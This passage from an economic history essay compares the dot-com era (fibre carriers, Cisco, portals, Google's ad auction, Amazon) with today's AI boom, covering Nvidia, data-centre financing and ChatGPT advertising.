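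Level 3 avoided bankruptcy and bought several of its weaker rivals, including Global Crossing in 2011. Internet traffic eventually grew beyond what Level 3's founders had needed for their plans. When CenturyLink agreed to buy the company in 2016, the offer was worth about $4.50 for each share that had cost around $130 in March 2000. Shareholders who bought at the 2000 price lost more than 95%, even though Level 3 was one of the industry's few survivors and demand had multiplied over those sixteen years.

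The suppliers fared no better. Smith reports that shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from nearly $100 to about $1, and that yearly revenue at Ciena, which made equipment for sending many colours of light through one fibre, dropped from $1.6 billion to $300 million. Lucent and Nortel had also lent customers money to buy their products. Lucent's commitments to such loans reached about $8 billion, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. When one of its customers, the young carrier Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 owing it more than $700 million, Lucent lost both the loan and the future orders. Nortel survived the crash and an accounting scandal but went bankrupt in January 2009. A group including Apple and Microsoft bought its patents, which were among its most valuable remaining assets, for $4.5 billion.

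### Who got the benefit

In 1998 an American company paid roughly $1,200 a month for each megabit per second of capacity to connect its network to the rest of the internet. The price fell to about $675 in 2000, $50 in 2006 and $5 in 2010.

YouTube launched in 2005 with free video, which used far more bandwidth than text. By the spring of 2006 it was reportedly spending about $1 million a month on bandwidth. At 2000 prices, the same traffic would have cost more than $13 million a month, which is more than the $11.5 million YouTube had raised from investors in total. Google bought it that October for $1.65 billion. Netflix, which began streaming films in 2007, also benefited from the lower bandwidth prices.

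The companies that gained most had not paid for the network, and several did not exist when the carriers were building it. After the crash, Odlyzko's paper *Internet Traffic Growth* predicted that carrying traffic over long distances would probably remain a commodity, and it has. Users and online services kept nearly all of the benefit.

Local connections were an exception. Most American homes could choose between one cable company and one telephone company for broadband, and those companies kept some pricing power because a rival would have had to dig up every street. Long-distance carriers were less protected because a rival could connect two cities with a single trench. The number of competitors in a particular place is therefore a better guide to profit than whether a company was a carrier.

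### Nvidia and Cisco

CTech's *OpenAI, Nvidia, and the bubble debate* calls Cisco the "Nvidia" of its day, and many investors make the same comparison. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Like Cisco, it sells to nearly every company in the boom. The table compares Cisco's best year before the crash with Nvidia's latest quarter, reported on 17 November 2026.

| | Cisco, year to July 2000 | Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 |
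|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $18.9 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Growth over a year earlier | 56% | 103% |
| Gross margin | about 64% | 75% |
| Net profit as a share of revenue | 14% | 56% |
| Share price over past year's earnings | 148 (March 2000) | 15 (November 2026) |

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) adds that data centres supplied about 93% of the revenue. Nvidia depends much more on a single boom than Cisco did, because Cisco sold to offices, universities and governments as well as carriers.

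The multiple of 15 comes from Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*, and follows a steep fall in the share price. But even at its record price, Nvidia would have cost only about 29 times the same earnings, a fifth of Cisco's multiple. If investors pay 25 times earnings again, Nvidia's yearly profit could fall by 40% and the shares would still be worth their November price. Cisco's profit had to grow more than sevenfold to hold its share price. In February 2024, Siegel wrote that AI shares were nowhere near the levels that had prompted his warning (Fortune, 2024).

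Nvidia is also an exception to Siegel's rule about companies priced at more than 100 times earnings. In June 2023 it was worth $1 trillion, about 200 times its profit for the previous year, which was a poor one. Its profits then rose so fast that shares bought at that price were still worth about three times as much after the fall of November 2026. A very high multiple can be right when profits are about to jump, and people who bought Cisco shares believed its profits were about to do so.

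A low price-to-earnings multiple doesn't prove that a stock is safe. Companies whose customers buy in waves often look cheapest when demand peaks, because the profits used to calculate the multiple are about to fall. Nvidia's shares trade at 15 times earnings, and those earnings depend on AI companies continuing to spend. The danger for Nvidia's shareholders is mainly that earnings will fall, whereas for Cisco's it was mainly the price they had paid for the shares.

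Cisco's results gave little warning of the downturn. In the quarter to January 2001, ten months after its shares peaked, revenue was still more than 50% higher than a year earlier. *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in its next financial year. That forecast is useful evidence of the orders Nvidia has now, but weaker evidence that customers will still want its chips in two years.

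Nvidia has made large commitments based on those orders. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion and a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, which implies production costs of about $37 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than ten quarters. They would run out much sooner if sales grow as planned, but if orders fell, Nvidia could be left with parts it can't sell, as Cisco was in 2001. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, about $150 billion more than its supplier commitments alone. Lucent also supported its own customers, though Nvidia can afford far larger losses.

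### A few large customers

No customer accounted for as much as a tenth of Cisco's sales in 2000. Nvidia's three largest direct buyers supplied 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of its financial year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Direct buyers can be firms that assemble servers for someone else, so revenue by type of customer is more informative about who finally pays. In the latest quarter, $60.1 billion, or 52%, came from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

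Nvidia's sales are concentrated among a few hyperscalers, which earn large profits from other businesses and are very unlikely to go bankrupt together the way Cisco's customers did. But Nvidia can lose a large part of its sales if one of them decides to buy less, and the hyperscalers also have the money and the motive to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do.

Nvidia increasingly depends on its other data-centre customers for growth. They spent $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and accounted for more than half of the increase in data-centre sales. They include ordinary companies and governments, as well as younger firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power and rely heavily on borrowed money. These younger firms are the closest equivalent to the carriers of 1999.

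### Data centres and fibre

The AI industry's capital expenditure, meaning spending on assets that last for years, goes mainly into building data centres. The industry spends far more on them than the carriers spent on their networks, even after adjusting for inflation. Whether a surplus of data centres would have the same consequences as the surplus of fibre depends on who pays, how long the equipment lasts and how much of it is in use.

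The carriers had little or no profit and built their networks with money from shareholders and lenders. Hyperscalers paid for most of their early AI spending out of profits, but that is changing. In November 2026, the Bank of England estimated that their AI-related bond issues would more than double that year, to over $305 billion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is nearly half of the $650 billion that the four largest planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026, though not all of the bond money goes to data centres.

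Hyperscalers can also use financing that is less visible than bonds. A separate company borrows the money, builds the data centre and rents it to the hyperscaler, which promises to cover some of the lenders' losses if it ever leaves. The debt belongs to the other company, but much of the risk stays with the hyperscaler. The Bank of England put hyperscalers' debts and commitments, including such arrangements, at more than $4 trillion. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips. In 2000 and 2001, carriers such as Global Crossing and Qwest sold each other capacity and reported the proceeds as revenue, which made demand look stronger than it was. Investing in a customer is more legitimate, but it can also make it harder to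 tell how much outside money is coming in.

The Bank worries most that trouble in one market will spread to others. If investors lower their expectations of AI revenue, the commitments become harder to refinance. Investors who bought AI shares with borrowed money then have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their loans. The Bank found that hedge funds had already made the recent price swings larger in this way, though with little effect outside the stock market so far.

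Nvidia lost 23% of its value, about $900 billion, in the week to 20 November 2026, the largest weekly loss for any company, according to *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026). Companies on the Nasdaq together lost more than $4 trillion that week and recovered part of it in the next. Some of the causes were particular to Nvidia. Its founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, according to *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (Betz, 2026). The SEC was also examining the company's accounting, though the investigation was at an early stage and might not lead to charges, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). The fall is therefore poor evidence that demand for AI computing has peaked, but it does show how quickly the shares, the cheapest source of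 new money, can lose value while reported profits are still doubling.

Fibre lasts much longer than AI chips. It can be used for 25 years or more, and new equipment at its ends can raise its capacity many times. Companies usually write off AI chips over five or six years, and a new generation can make them uneconomic sooner because the old ones use more electricity for the same work. If demand took four years to catch up with supply after a crash, fibre would lose about a sixth of its useful life, while chips with a six-year life would lose two thirds of theirs. YouTube could use cables from 1999, but a start-up in 2032 will have little use for chips from 2026. Data-centre buildings and their power connections last much longer than chips, so they would be more useful to later companies, but chips and other computing equipment make up more than half of a data centre's cost.

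Most of the fibre was unused from the day the carriers laid it, whereas AI providers have mostly been short of computing power in 2025 and 2026 and have put new chips to work quickly. This is the best reason to doubt that data centres will repeat the history of fibre. But chips can be in constant use without customers paying enough for their work. The large majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and AI providers use many chips to train models that have yet to earn anything. If investors stopped covering the gap between what customers pay and what the computing costs, part of the present demand would disappear.

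A surplus of computing power could help AI providers, which buy it as YouTube bought bandwidth. But it would also reduce costs for their competitors, including the firms that host open-weight models, so customers might end up with most of the saving. The effect on each provider would also depend on its contracts. Odlyzko observed that carriers were selling capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts that were really good for only about three years, because by then a customer would need almost ten times as much capacity and could buy it far more cheaply. YouTube was lucky to start buying after prices had fallen. To the extent that OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of computing commitments fix its prices and quantities in advance, a glut would leave it paying more than a rival that had waited.

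## AOL, Yahoo and Excite, and the search company they overlooked

In the late 1990s, many forecasters expected the lasting profits from the internet to go to AOL, Yahoo and Excite, which dealt with users every day. The carriers that built the long-distance network had little contact with those users. AOL sold dial-up access and showed subscribers its own news, chat rooms and shops as soon as they connected. Yahoo had begun as a directory of websites and Excite as a search engine, but by 1998 both were portals, with free email, share prices, weather and chat.

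### The television networks of the internet

Portals reminded people of American broadcasting, where three networks had held most of the audience for decades. In 1998 the research firm GartnerGroup predicted that by 2000 five portals would be as firmly established as the television networks, according to InternetNews' *By 2000, Portals Will Be Like TV Networks*. It warned that companies with no portal strategy by mid-1999 risked missing the opportunity. Mike Slade, who ran an internet division at Disney, compared the moment to "1950s television" in InternetNews' *Media Giants Buy Into the Net*. InternetNews' *Big Content Sites Throw E-Commerce Pitch* quoted a 1998 forecast that AOL, Yahoo and Excite were becoming "the landlords who rent out space" to online shops.

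A sceptical article in Salon (1998) said that no word in the language had a more inflated value than "portal". When a reader asked whether the many new portals would reduce the value of each one, the analyst Harmon (1998), in *eMailbag Monday*, replied that new cable channels had not reduced the value of the broadcast networks. Forecasters were also cautious about naming every winner. In 1999 Barry Parr of the research firm IDC told the Mail & Guardian that AOL and Yahoo would be two of the big three, with the third "To Be Determined".

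The table gives the three companies' audiences and their value at or near the height of the boom. Excite appears as Excite@Home because @Home, which sold internet access over cable television lines, bought it in 1999.

| | AOL | Yahoo | Excite@Home |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Home visitors, March 2000 | 48.5 million | 45.8 million | 23.6 million |
| Time per home visitor that month | 29 minutes | 66 minutes | 28 minutes |
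| Visitors, December 2000 | 60.6 million | 54.6 million | 30.8 million |
| Market value | $222 billion (December 1999) | $125 billion (January 2000) | $14 billion (September 1999) |

The March figures come from ClickZ's *Top 25 Web Properties of March 2000*. The December figures, which a different firm measured, come from ClickZ's *Top 50 Digital Media/Web Properties of December 2000*. AOL's value is its peak (CNNMoney, 2010). Excite@Home's value, from InternetNews' *New Internet Giants Roam The Street*, dates from some months after its peak. Yahoo's value comes from *Yahoo!* by the columnist Tobias (2000), who joked that if the shares quadrupled in each of the next two years, Yahoo would be the first $2 trillion company. By October, Yahoo's shares had fallen by about three quarters from their peak (Tobias, 2000, *The Market Collapse*).

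GartnerGroup's forecast about audiences was correct, including its timing. In March 2000, the five companies with the most home visitors were AOL, Yahoo, Microsoft's MSN, Lycos and Excite@Home, all of which ran portals. The comparison with television failed because those audiences were worth less than television audiences had been. Television viewers in the 1950s could receive only a few channels, so advertisers who wanted to reach the public had to pay one of a few sellers. Web users could reach any site as easily as a portal, and every new page created more space for advertisements.

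For a time, advertisers paid portals as if ad space were scarce. Forrester's *The Portal Race Is Over*, a forecast from about 2000, put AOL, Yahoo and MSN together at 15% of internet traffic and 45% of internet advertising. By those figures, they earned more than four times as much advertising revenue per unit of traffic as the rest of the web.

### The merger of AOL and Time Warner

On 10 January 2000 AOL announced that it would buy Time Warner, which owned film studios, magazines, television channels and a large cable network. According to *That's AOL folks…* (Johnson, 2000), Time Warner's shareholders would receive 1.5 shares in the new company for each share they held, and AOL's shareholders would receive one. The offer, the most expensive takeover up to then, valued Time Warner at about $165 billion, twice its price the Friday before, or $182 billion including its debts.

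AOL's shareholders would own 55% of the combined company, although Time Warner's ordinary media businesses would initially supply about 70% of its profit. Because AOL's internet shares were so highly priced, its shareholders would get a larger share of the profit than their company contributed. The merger was much better for them than for Time Warner's shareholders, even though Time Warner's shares rose sharply on the day it was announced.

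Scott Ehrens, an analyst at Bear Stearns, told Johnson that if the two companies' mantra was content, "this alliance is unbeatable". The FTC (2000), one of the two American competition authorities, also took the combined company's power seriously, and approved the merger that December on condition that Time Warner open its cable system to competing internet providers.

### How broadband undermined AOL

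AOL's first problem after the merger was advertising. Many of its advertisers were internet start-ups spending their investors' money, and like Cisco's customers, they stopped buying when the money ran out. In 2002 the combined company wrote off nearly $99 billion, according to Fortune's *15 years later lessons from the failed AOL Time Warner merger* (2015), and the value of its shares eventually fell from $226 billion to about $20 billion. The SEC also accused AOL of inflating its advertising revenue, and Time Warner paid $300 million in 2005 to settle.

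Broadband did slower but more lasting damage to AOL. A dial-up modem could call any access provider over an ordinary phone line, so AOL could sell internet access to a home without owning the line. With broadband, the cable or telephone company that owned the line usually sold the access itself, so customers who switched had little reason to keep paying AOL about $20 a month as well.

AOL's managers knew this, and they wanted the merger partly for Time Warner's cable network. But that network served only about 20% of American homes with cable. For the other 80%, AOL still had to bargain with companies that didn't need it.

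At the time of the merger only 3% of Americans had broadband, so AOL's position still looked strong. The economist Thomas Hazlett calculates that in 2000 AOL had three times as many subscribers as the whole American high-speed market. Scientific American's *Convergence of old and new media remained elusive* reports that AOL's dial-up customers later fell from 26 million to 5.4 million, and that AOL charged for email until 2006 while Yahoo, Google and Microsoft's Hotmail gave it away. Even then, the remaining dial-up customers brought in 43% of AOL's revenue. AOL remained a decent business for some years, as Meeker and DePuy had expected even in their worst case, but it was worth far less than $222 billion. Time Warner separated from AOL in 2009, and Verizon bought it in 2015 for $4.4 billion.

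### Why portals treated search as a cheap feature

Portals mostly sold display advertisements, the banners and pictures around a page, and charged by the number of times people saw them, so better search results could reduce their revenue. If a portal charged $10 per thousand views and showed one advertisement on each page, a visitor who read ten pages would bring in 10 cents, while one who found the right link through search and left after two pages would bring in 2 cents.

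Managers therefore aimed for "stickiness", the ability to keep people on the site. MacManus recounts in *Portals in 1998* that Excite's chief executive, George Bell, told Wired magazine that content would set Excite apart from Yahoo, and that Excite would one day have Mick Jagger in its chat rooms during a Rolling Stones tour. Portals needed a search engine, but they could buy the results from a supplier. Excite supplied them to Netscape's portal.

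Google began as BackRub, a research project by Stanford graduate students Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Most search engines relied heavily on the words in a page to rank it. Page and Brin also treated each link from one page to another as a vote, and gave more weight to votes from pages that were themselves well linked. A page could then rank highly because other people had found it useful, even if it didn't repeat the search term often.

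Excite had a chance to buy this technology between about 1997 and 1999, and the participants disagree about what happened. *Excite passed up buying Google for $750,000 in 1999* (Weintraub, 2010) gives the usual version, in which Page and Brin asked for $1 million and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla talked them down to $750,000. In Bell's fuller account to the Internet History Podcast, Excite ran hundreds of common searches on both engines over several weeks and saw little difference. The price was $750,000 in cash plus about 1% of Excite, but Page also insisted that Excite replace its own search technology with Google's. Bell had hundreds of engineers and thought the company might not survive the upheaval.

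The journalist Steven Levy tells it differently in his book *In the Plex*. He writes that Page wanted $1.6 million, and that when the engines were compared on the query "Internet", Excite returned Chinese pages while BackRub returned instructions for using a browser. According to Levy, Bell was upset because such good results would send visitors away. Bell calls this "baloney". BGR's *The Crazy Story Of How Larry Page Failed To Sell Google* adds that Excite wanted search only 80% as good as its competitors'.

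Both versions rely on what people remembered more than a decade later, and Bell had an obvious reason to prefer his own. But in both, Excite's managers thought better search would bring too little profit to justify the trouble. If Bell remembered the terms correctly, the headline price also understates the deal. @Home paid $7.8 billion for Excite, which would have made 1% of the company worth about $78 million, a hundred times the cash.

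Page did not foresee how much money search would make either. He estimated that BackRub would bring Excite 10% more traffic and $47 million more advertising revenue a year. That was far above the asking price, but the money would have come from the portal's existing business, with more visitors seeing more advertisements.

Yahoo was less attached to search technology, since its strength was its directory. In June 2000 it replaced Inktomi with Google as its supplier of search results. Millions of people saw Google's name on Yahoo's results pages, which helped Google attract users to its own site. The fees Yahoo paid mattered much less to Google. By 2003 they made up under 3% of its net revenue, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google IPO To Happen, Files For Public Offering*, which means less than $29 million. Yahoo replaced Google's results with its own technology in 2004, as eWeek reported,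 but by then Google no longer needed the contract.

### How search became profitable

Some forecasters saw that portals were overcharging. Forrester reported around 2000 that retailers wanted to pay for results instead of visibility, and expected Excite and similarly sized portals to lose most of their advertising by 2004. It was right about both, but it also predicted that 57% of online advertising would go to specialised websites and to networks that paid other sites for sending them customers. Instead, search engines had about 40% of American online advertising by 2004.

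GoTo.com, a search engine that the entrepreneur Bill Gross launched in 1998, built the first large business selling search results. Advertisers bid for a keyword such as "flowers", and GoTo listed them in order of their bids. An advertiser paid only when someone clicked, and paid the full amount of the bid. GoTo had discovered that a florist will pay far more to reach a person who types "flowers", and may be about to buy some, than to show a banner to someone reading the weather.

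GoTo's auction had two weaknesses. The highest bidder could hold the first position with an ad that hardly anyone clicked, which annoyed users and earned GoTo little. Advertisers also paid exactly what they bid, so they kept lowering their bids to just above the next-highest one, then raising them when a rival bid more.

Google adopted the auction in stages, according to its *Form S-1* (2004), the filing for its flotation. In early 2000 its sales staff began selling text ads next to search results, priced by how often people saw them. Late that year Google launched AdWords, which let any business buy such ads online. In early 2002 it began charging for AdWords by the click and ranking ads by a combination of the bid and the share of viewers who clicked. It also reduced each advertiser's price to the minimum needed to keep its position.

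In an invented example, a shoe shop and a prize-draw website both want the only advertising space beside searches for "running shoes". The shop will pay up to $0.40 a click, and 5% of the people who see its advertisement click on it. The prize draw will pay up to $1.00 a click, but only 1% of the people who see its advertisement click on it.

| For every 1,000 searches | Ranking by bid alone | Ranking by bid × click rate |
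|---|---:|---:|
| Shoe shop's score | 0.40 | 0.40 × 5% = 0.020 |
| Prize draw's score | 1.00 | 1.00 × 1% = 0.010 |
| Winner | Prize draw | Shoe shop |
| Lowest price that wins, per click | $0.41 | $0.21 |
| Clicks | 10 | 50 |
| Search engine's revenue | $4.10 | $10.50 |

With ranking by bid alone, the prize draw only has to beat the shop's $0.40. With Google's ranking, the shop needs a score just above 0.010, which takes about $0.21 per click at a click rate of 5%. The search engine earns more than twice as much, although each click costs half as much. Users see an advertisement for shoes, and the shop has no reason to keep changing its bid.

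Under this system Google made money when users clicked on an advertisement and left for another site. Portals had found search unattractive because it sent users away. Better results brought more users, who attracted more advertisers, and with more of them bidding, Google had a better choice of advertisements for each search. Good results took a great deal of computing, but Google kept the cost low by using cheap machines.

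The S-1 gives the results. Net revenue is what Google kept after paying other websites for carrying its advertisements.

| Year | Net revenue, $ million | Operating profit or loss, $ million | Share of revenue from advertising |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1999 | 0.2 | −6.5 | |
| 2000 | 19.1 | −14.7 | |
| 2001 | 86.4 | 11.0 | 77% |
| 2002 | 347.8 | 186.5 | 92% |
| 2003 | 961.9 | 342.5 | 95% |

Google grew during what its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* calls "a lengthy downturn in ad spending on the web". Yahoo's revenue fell by about 35% in 2001, from $1.1 billion to $717 million, while Google's more than quadrupled. The growth rates are not a fair comparison, because Google had started from almost nothing. But Google also had a safer customer base, since no advertiser supplied more than 3% of its net revenue.

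Even in 2004, some observers judged Google as a portal. InternetNews' *Google Files For $2.7B Public Offering* found no evidence that Google could manage the deals needed "to build a destination site". That August, Google priced its shares at $85 (Google, 2004), which valued the company at about $23 billion, or more than 200 times its 2003 net profit. A charge for staff shares had depressed that profit, but the price still looked high. By the end of 2024 the shares were worth about ninety times as much. An investor could have done well by buying them once they reached the stock market, and by then the numbers that explained Google's success were already in a public filing.

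### What became of Excite and Yahoo

Excite@Home filed for bankruptcy in September 2001 and agreed to sell its broadband business to AT&T for $307 million, according to CNNfn's *Excite to file for Ch. 11* (2001). Two months later the website iWon bought the Excite portal for $10 million (Streaming Media's *Life After Excite@Home*). Excite had been among the four most visited web companies in America less than a year earlier, so its large audience evidently did not protect it.

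Yahoo lasted much longer. In 2002 it reportedly offered about $3 billion for Google, whose founders wanted more. The next year it bought GoTo, by then called Overture, for $1.6 billion. This gave it the leading rival to Google's auction, and in 2004 Google gave Yahoo 2.7 million shares to settle disputes that included one over Overture's patent. But Yahoo kept ranking advertisements by bid alone until 2007. In 2008 it rejected Microsoft's offer of about $45 billion for the whole company, and in 2009 it agreed to hand its search engine over to Microsoft.

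Verizon bought Yahoo's internet business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion. By then, most of the value of Yahoo's shares came from the stake Yahoo had bought in the Chinese company Alibaba in 2005. MacManus notes that in 2025 the same private equity firm owned AOL and Yahoo, and that Yahoo's site was still among the most visited in the world. Someone who predicted in 1997 that tens of millions of people would still use Yahoo decades later would have been right, but could have lost most of the money they invested in Yahoo in January 2000.

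### When a component looks like a commodity

Excite's managers compared two search engines and concluded that customers would hardly notice the difference, much as Evans and Gruber conclude about today's chatbots. Search, which they had dismissed, became the most profitable part of the web. This is a good reason to distrust a confident claim that AI models will earn little because several seem equally good.

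This history is a poor reason to expect the opposite. Portals also regarded email, weather and share prices as cheap features, and they were right about those. Google never earned much from selling search results to other websites. In 2003 it made $45 million from licensing and other sales, compared with $772 million from advertisements on its own sites. Google needed better search to attract users, but most of its profit came from owning the page where they searched and from an advertising auction whose basic idea another company had invented. If Google had remained only a supplier to Yahoo, the portals' low opinion of search might have looked correct.

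AI providers have both kinds of business. Selling access to a model resembles licensing search results to Yahoo, except that model access already brings in billions of dollars. ChatGPT resembles Google's own site, if OpenAI can earn similar profits from what its users do there.

### Whether chatbots resemble portals or search

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 31 August, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. OpenAI's finance chief said the annual rate had reached $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3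 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate is extrapolated from some of the busiest shopping days of the year, so January's rate will be more informative.

The way OpenAI chooses advertisements is much closer to Google's method than to a portal's. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a language model that infers what a user wants from several turns of conversation, followed by an auction. A conversation can reveal more than a search for "running shoes", because the user may also have mentioned a sore knee, a budget and a race in May, which is most of what a shop needs to know. OpenAI also runs ad selection separately from the system that writes the answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Google kept payment from influencing its search results for a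 similar reason, since users may leave if they suspect that advertisers paid for the answers.

In other ways a chatbot is more like a portal. People use it for homework, writing and conversation, when they may not want to buy anything, and a good answer often gives them no reason to leave. Most Google searches have no commercial purpose either, but a person looking at a page of links is already choosing where to go next. Advertisers will learn from their sales whether this difference matters. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several agencies complained in late August that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT advertisements. The number of advertisers has risen sharply since then, which suggests that many others think the advertisements are worth trying.

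The revenue is still small for the size of the audience. $3 billion a year from more than a billion weekly users is less than $3 each. For a person who sends 500 messages a year, that is about 0.6 cents a message, which has to cover OpenAI's computing. (The average is higher among users who see advertisements, because some users pay for a subscription without them.) In 2002, by comparison, data centres and the other direct costs of Google's service took only 11.5% of its net revenue.

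OpenAI also faces stronger competition for advertising than Google did in its early years. The portals had large audiences but no good search auction, and Yahoo took years to build one that ranked ads properly. Google now has the auction, the advertisers and its own chatbot, and its search advertising brought in nearly $200 billion in 2024. If ads beside AI answers prove as profitable as ads beside search results, Google can sell them to its existing customers.

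## Amazon and Apple, written off in 1997

In 1997, well-informed people who looked at Amazon and Apple expected them to fail. Both were public companies with published accounts, whereas the research project that Excite's managers misjudged was little known outside Stanford.

### The case against Amazon

George Colony, the founder of the research firm Forrester, called the online bookseller "Amazon.toast", a nickname that Caslon's timeline of Amazon dates to 1997. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, recalled it in 2018 as the most memorable of many negative headlines, according to Fox Business' *How Jeff Bezos helped Amazon overcome a major competitor*. At the time of the nickname, Barnes & Noble, the largest American bookseller, had just opened its own website. By Bezos's account, Barnes & Noble had 30,000 employees and $3 billion in yearly sales, while Amazon had 125 employees and sales of about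 $60 million.

Colony doubted the web as a whole. *The Sky Is Falling, The Web Is Dead* (Smith, 2025) describes how he pronounced it dead or dying over 30 years, at first because its pages were not interactive enough. He assumed that something else would replace the web, but the web acquired the features he found missing.

But even people who believed in online shopping could doubt Amazon. In *Why Barnes & Noble May Crush Amazon*, published in Fortune, Stross (1997) argued that storing and moving books was harder than building an attractive website, which Barnes & Noble had done quickly. Barnes & Noble could deliver faster because it kept 400,000 titles in a New Jersey warehouse, while Amazon stocked only some bestsellers and ordered the rest after a customer had paid. Barnes & Noble also bought more books than anyone else, so publishers gave it the best prices, and when it took 30% off all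 hardcovers, Amazon had to match the discount. Amazon had lost $6.7 million in its latest quarter, and building warehouses to catch up would add the costs it had boasted of avoiding.

This is Teece's theory applied to bookselling. The website was easy to copy, so the profit should have gone to the company with the warehouse, the supplier contracts and the famous name. Jesse Berst had used similar reasoning when he correctly predicted that Microsoft would beat Netscape.

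It failed here partly because Barnes & Noble's assets suited the new business less well than they seemed to. The journalist Brad Stone explains in *The Everything Store* that the company's warehouses sent large shipments to a fixed number of shops. It took a long time to learn how to post one or two books to each of a million homes. Barnes & Noble also had shops to protect. A discounted book sold online could replace a full-price sale in one of them, whereas Microsoft lost nothing on Windows when it gave its browser away. Stross noticed this conflict and thought it less serious than Amazon's dependence on its website. Because of that dependence, Amazon had strong reason to keep spending on the website and on delivery, and in 1999 alone it expanded its warehouse space from about 300,000 square feet to more than 5 million.

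Investors changed their minds quickly. By August 1998, Amazon was worth $6.4 billion and Barnes & Noble $2.7 billion, according to *Book 'Em* (Harmon, 1998).

### How Amazon survived the crash

Stross was right that profits were a long way off.

| Year | Sales, $ billion | Net profit or loss, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1997 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| 1998 | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| 1999 | 1.64 | −0.72 |
| 2000 | 2.76 | −1.41 |
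| 2001 | 3.12 | −0.57 |
| 2002 | 3.93 | −0.15 |
| 2003 | 5.26 | 0.04 |

Amazon lost about $3 billion in the six years before its first annual profit, which was $35 million according to *'I predict one day Amazon will fail'* (Glodek, 2026). Its profits did not make up for its earlier losses until 2009.

Amazon could lose that much because investors kept lending it money, and its last large loan was luckily timed. In February 2000, a few weeks before technology shares peaked, it sold bonds worth about $680 million to European investors. That June, Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of cash within a year. The company closed warehouses, cut 1,300 jobs and ended 2001 with about $1 billion in cash and securities. Without the bonds it would have had about $300 million, less than it owed its suppliers. Customers also paid by card at once, while Amazon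 paid suppliers weeks later, so growing sales brought in cash even while the company made losses.

Other companies tried the same strategy of growing fast and earning money later. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* describes how the online grocer Webvan signed a $1 billion contract for 26 automated warehouses after taking in $395,000 in half a year. Webvan and the toy seller eToys both went bankrupt in 2001. Investors had justified such spending by citing network effects, but a shopper gains little from other people buying the same new toys or groceries. In 2000 Forrester predicted that weak finances, competition and departing investors would put most online retailers out of business by 2001. About half of a random sample of companies that had sought venture capital in 1999 survived for five years, so Forrester was too gloomy if online retailers fared like other start-ups. Still,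 several companies much like Amazon did fail, as some forecasters had expected Amazon to.

Amazon's shares fell from about $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in September 2001. Someone who bought when the company went public in 1997 paid $1.50 a share, adjusted for later splits, and still had four times their money at the bottom. Investors who bought at the peak waited almost ten years to break even. BNN Bloomberg (2019) points out that investors could not tell during such falls whether they owned the next great company or the next Enron.

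### How Amazon came to rent out computers

Even after Amazon moved to cheap Linux servers, its programmers lost time on every new project arranging storage and computing power. Its engineers began to build these as shared services that any team could use through a standard interface. Managers then realised that outside programmers had the same problem. Amazon opened its storage service to the public in March 2006, at 15 cents per gigabyte a month, and in August it began renting out small servers for 10 cents an hour. This way of renting out computing over the internet became known as the cloud.

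In 2000, a start-up might have spent $100,000 on a Sun server before it had any visitors. In 2006, it could rent ten small servers from Amazon for about $720 a month, add more on a busy day and stop paying if the idea failed. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, dismissed as a myth the popular story that the company was selling capacity left idle outside the Christmas season. He said customers would have used up the spare capacity within two months.

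Sun saw the same opportunity and opened a rental service in March 2006, at $1 per processor per hour. It suited large calculations that customers submitted and waited for, but was of little use for running a website. Sun also depended on selling servers at high margins, so a cheap rental service would have competed with its main business, much as Barnes & Noble's website competed with its shops. Amazon sold no servers and was used to thin margins. In 2024 the cloud business brought in 17% of Amazon's revenue and 58% of its operating profit.

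The people who were right about Amazon in 1997, including Meeker, were right about its prospects as a shop. In about 2003, Forrester listed technology platforms as one of three businesses Amazon might develop, along with retail and a shopping portal, but treated having three directions as an "identity crisis".

### Apple in 1997

Apple's sales fell from $11.1 billion in its 1995 financial year to $7.1 billion in the year to September 1997, when it lost just over $1 billion. Josh Bernoff, then an analyst at Forrester, recalls in *I predicted Apple would die* that he wrote the company off in 1996 after a visit from its chief executive, Gil Amelio. Apple had no compelling products, little chance of selling to large companies and dwindling cash.

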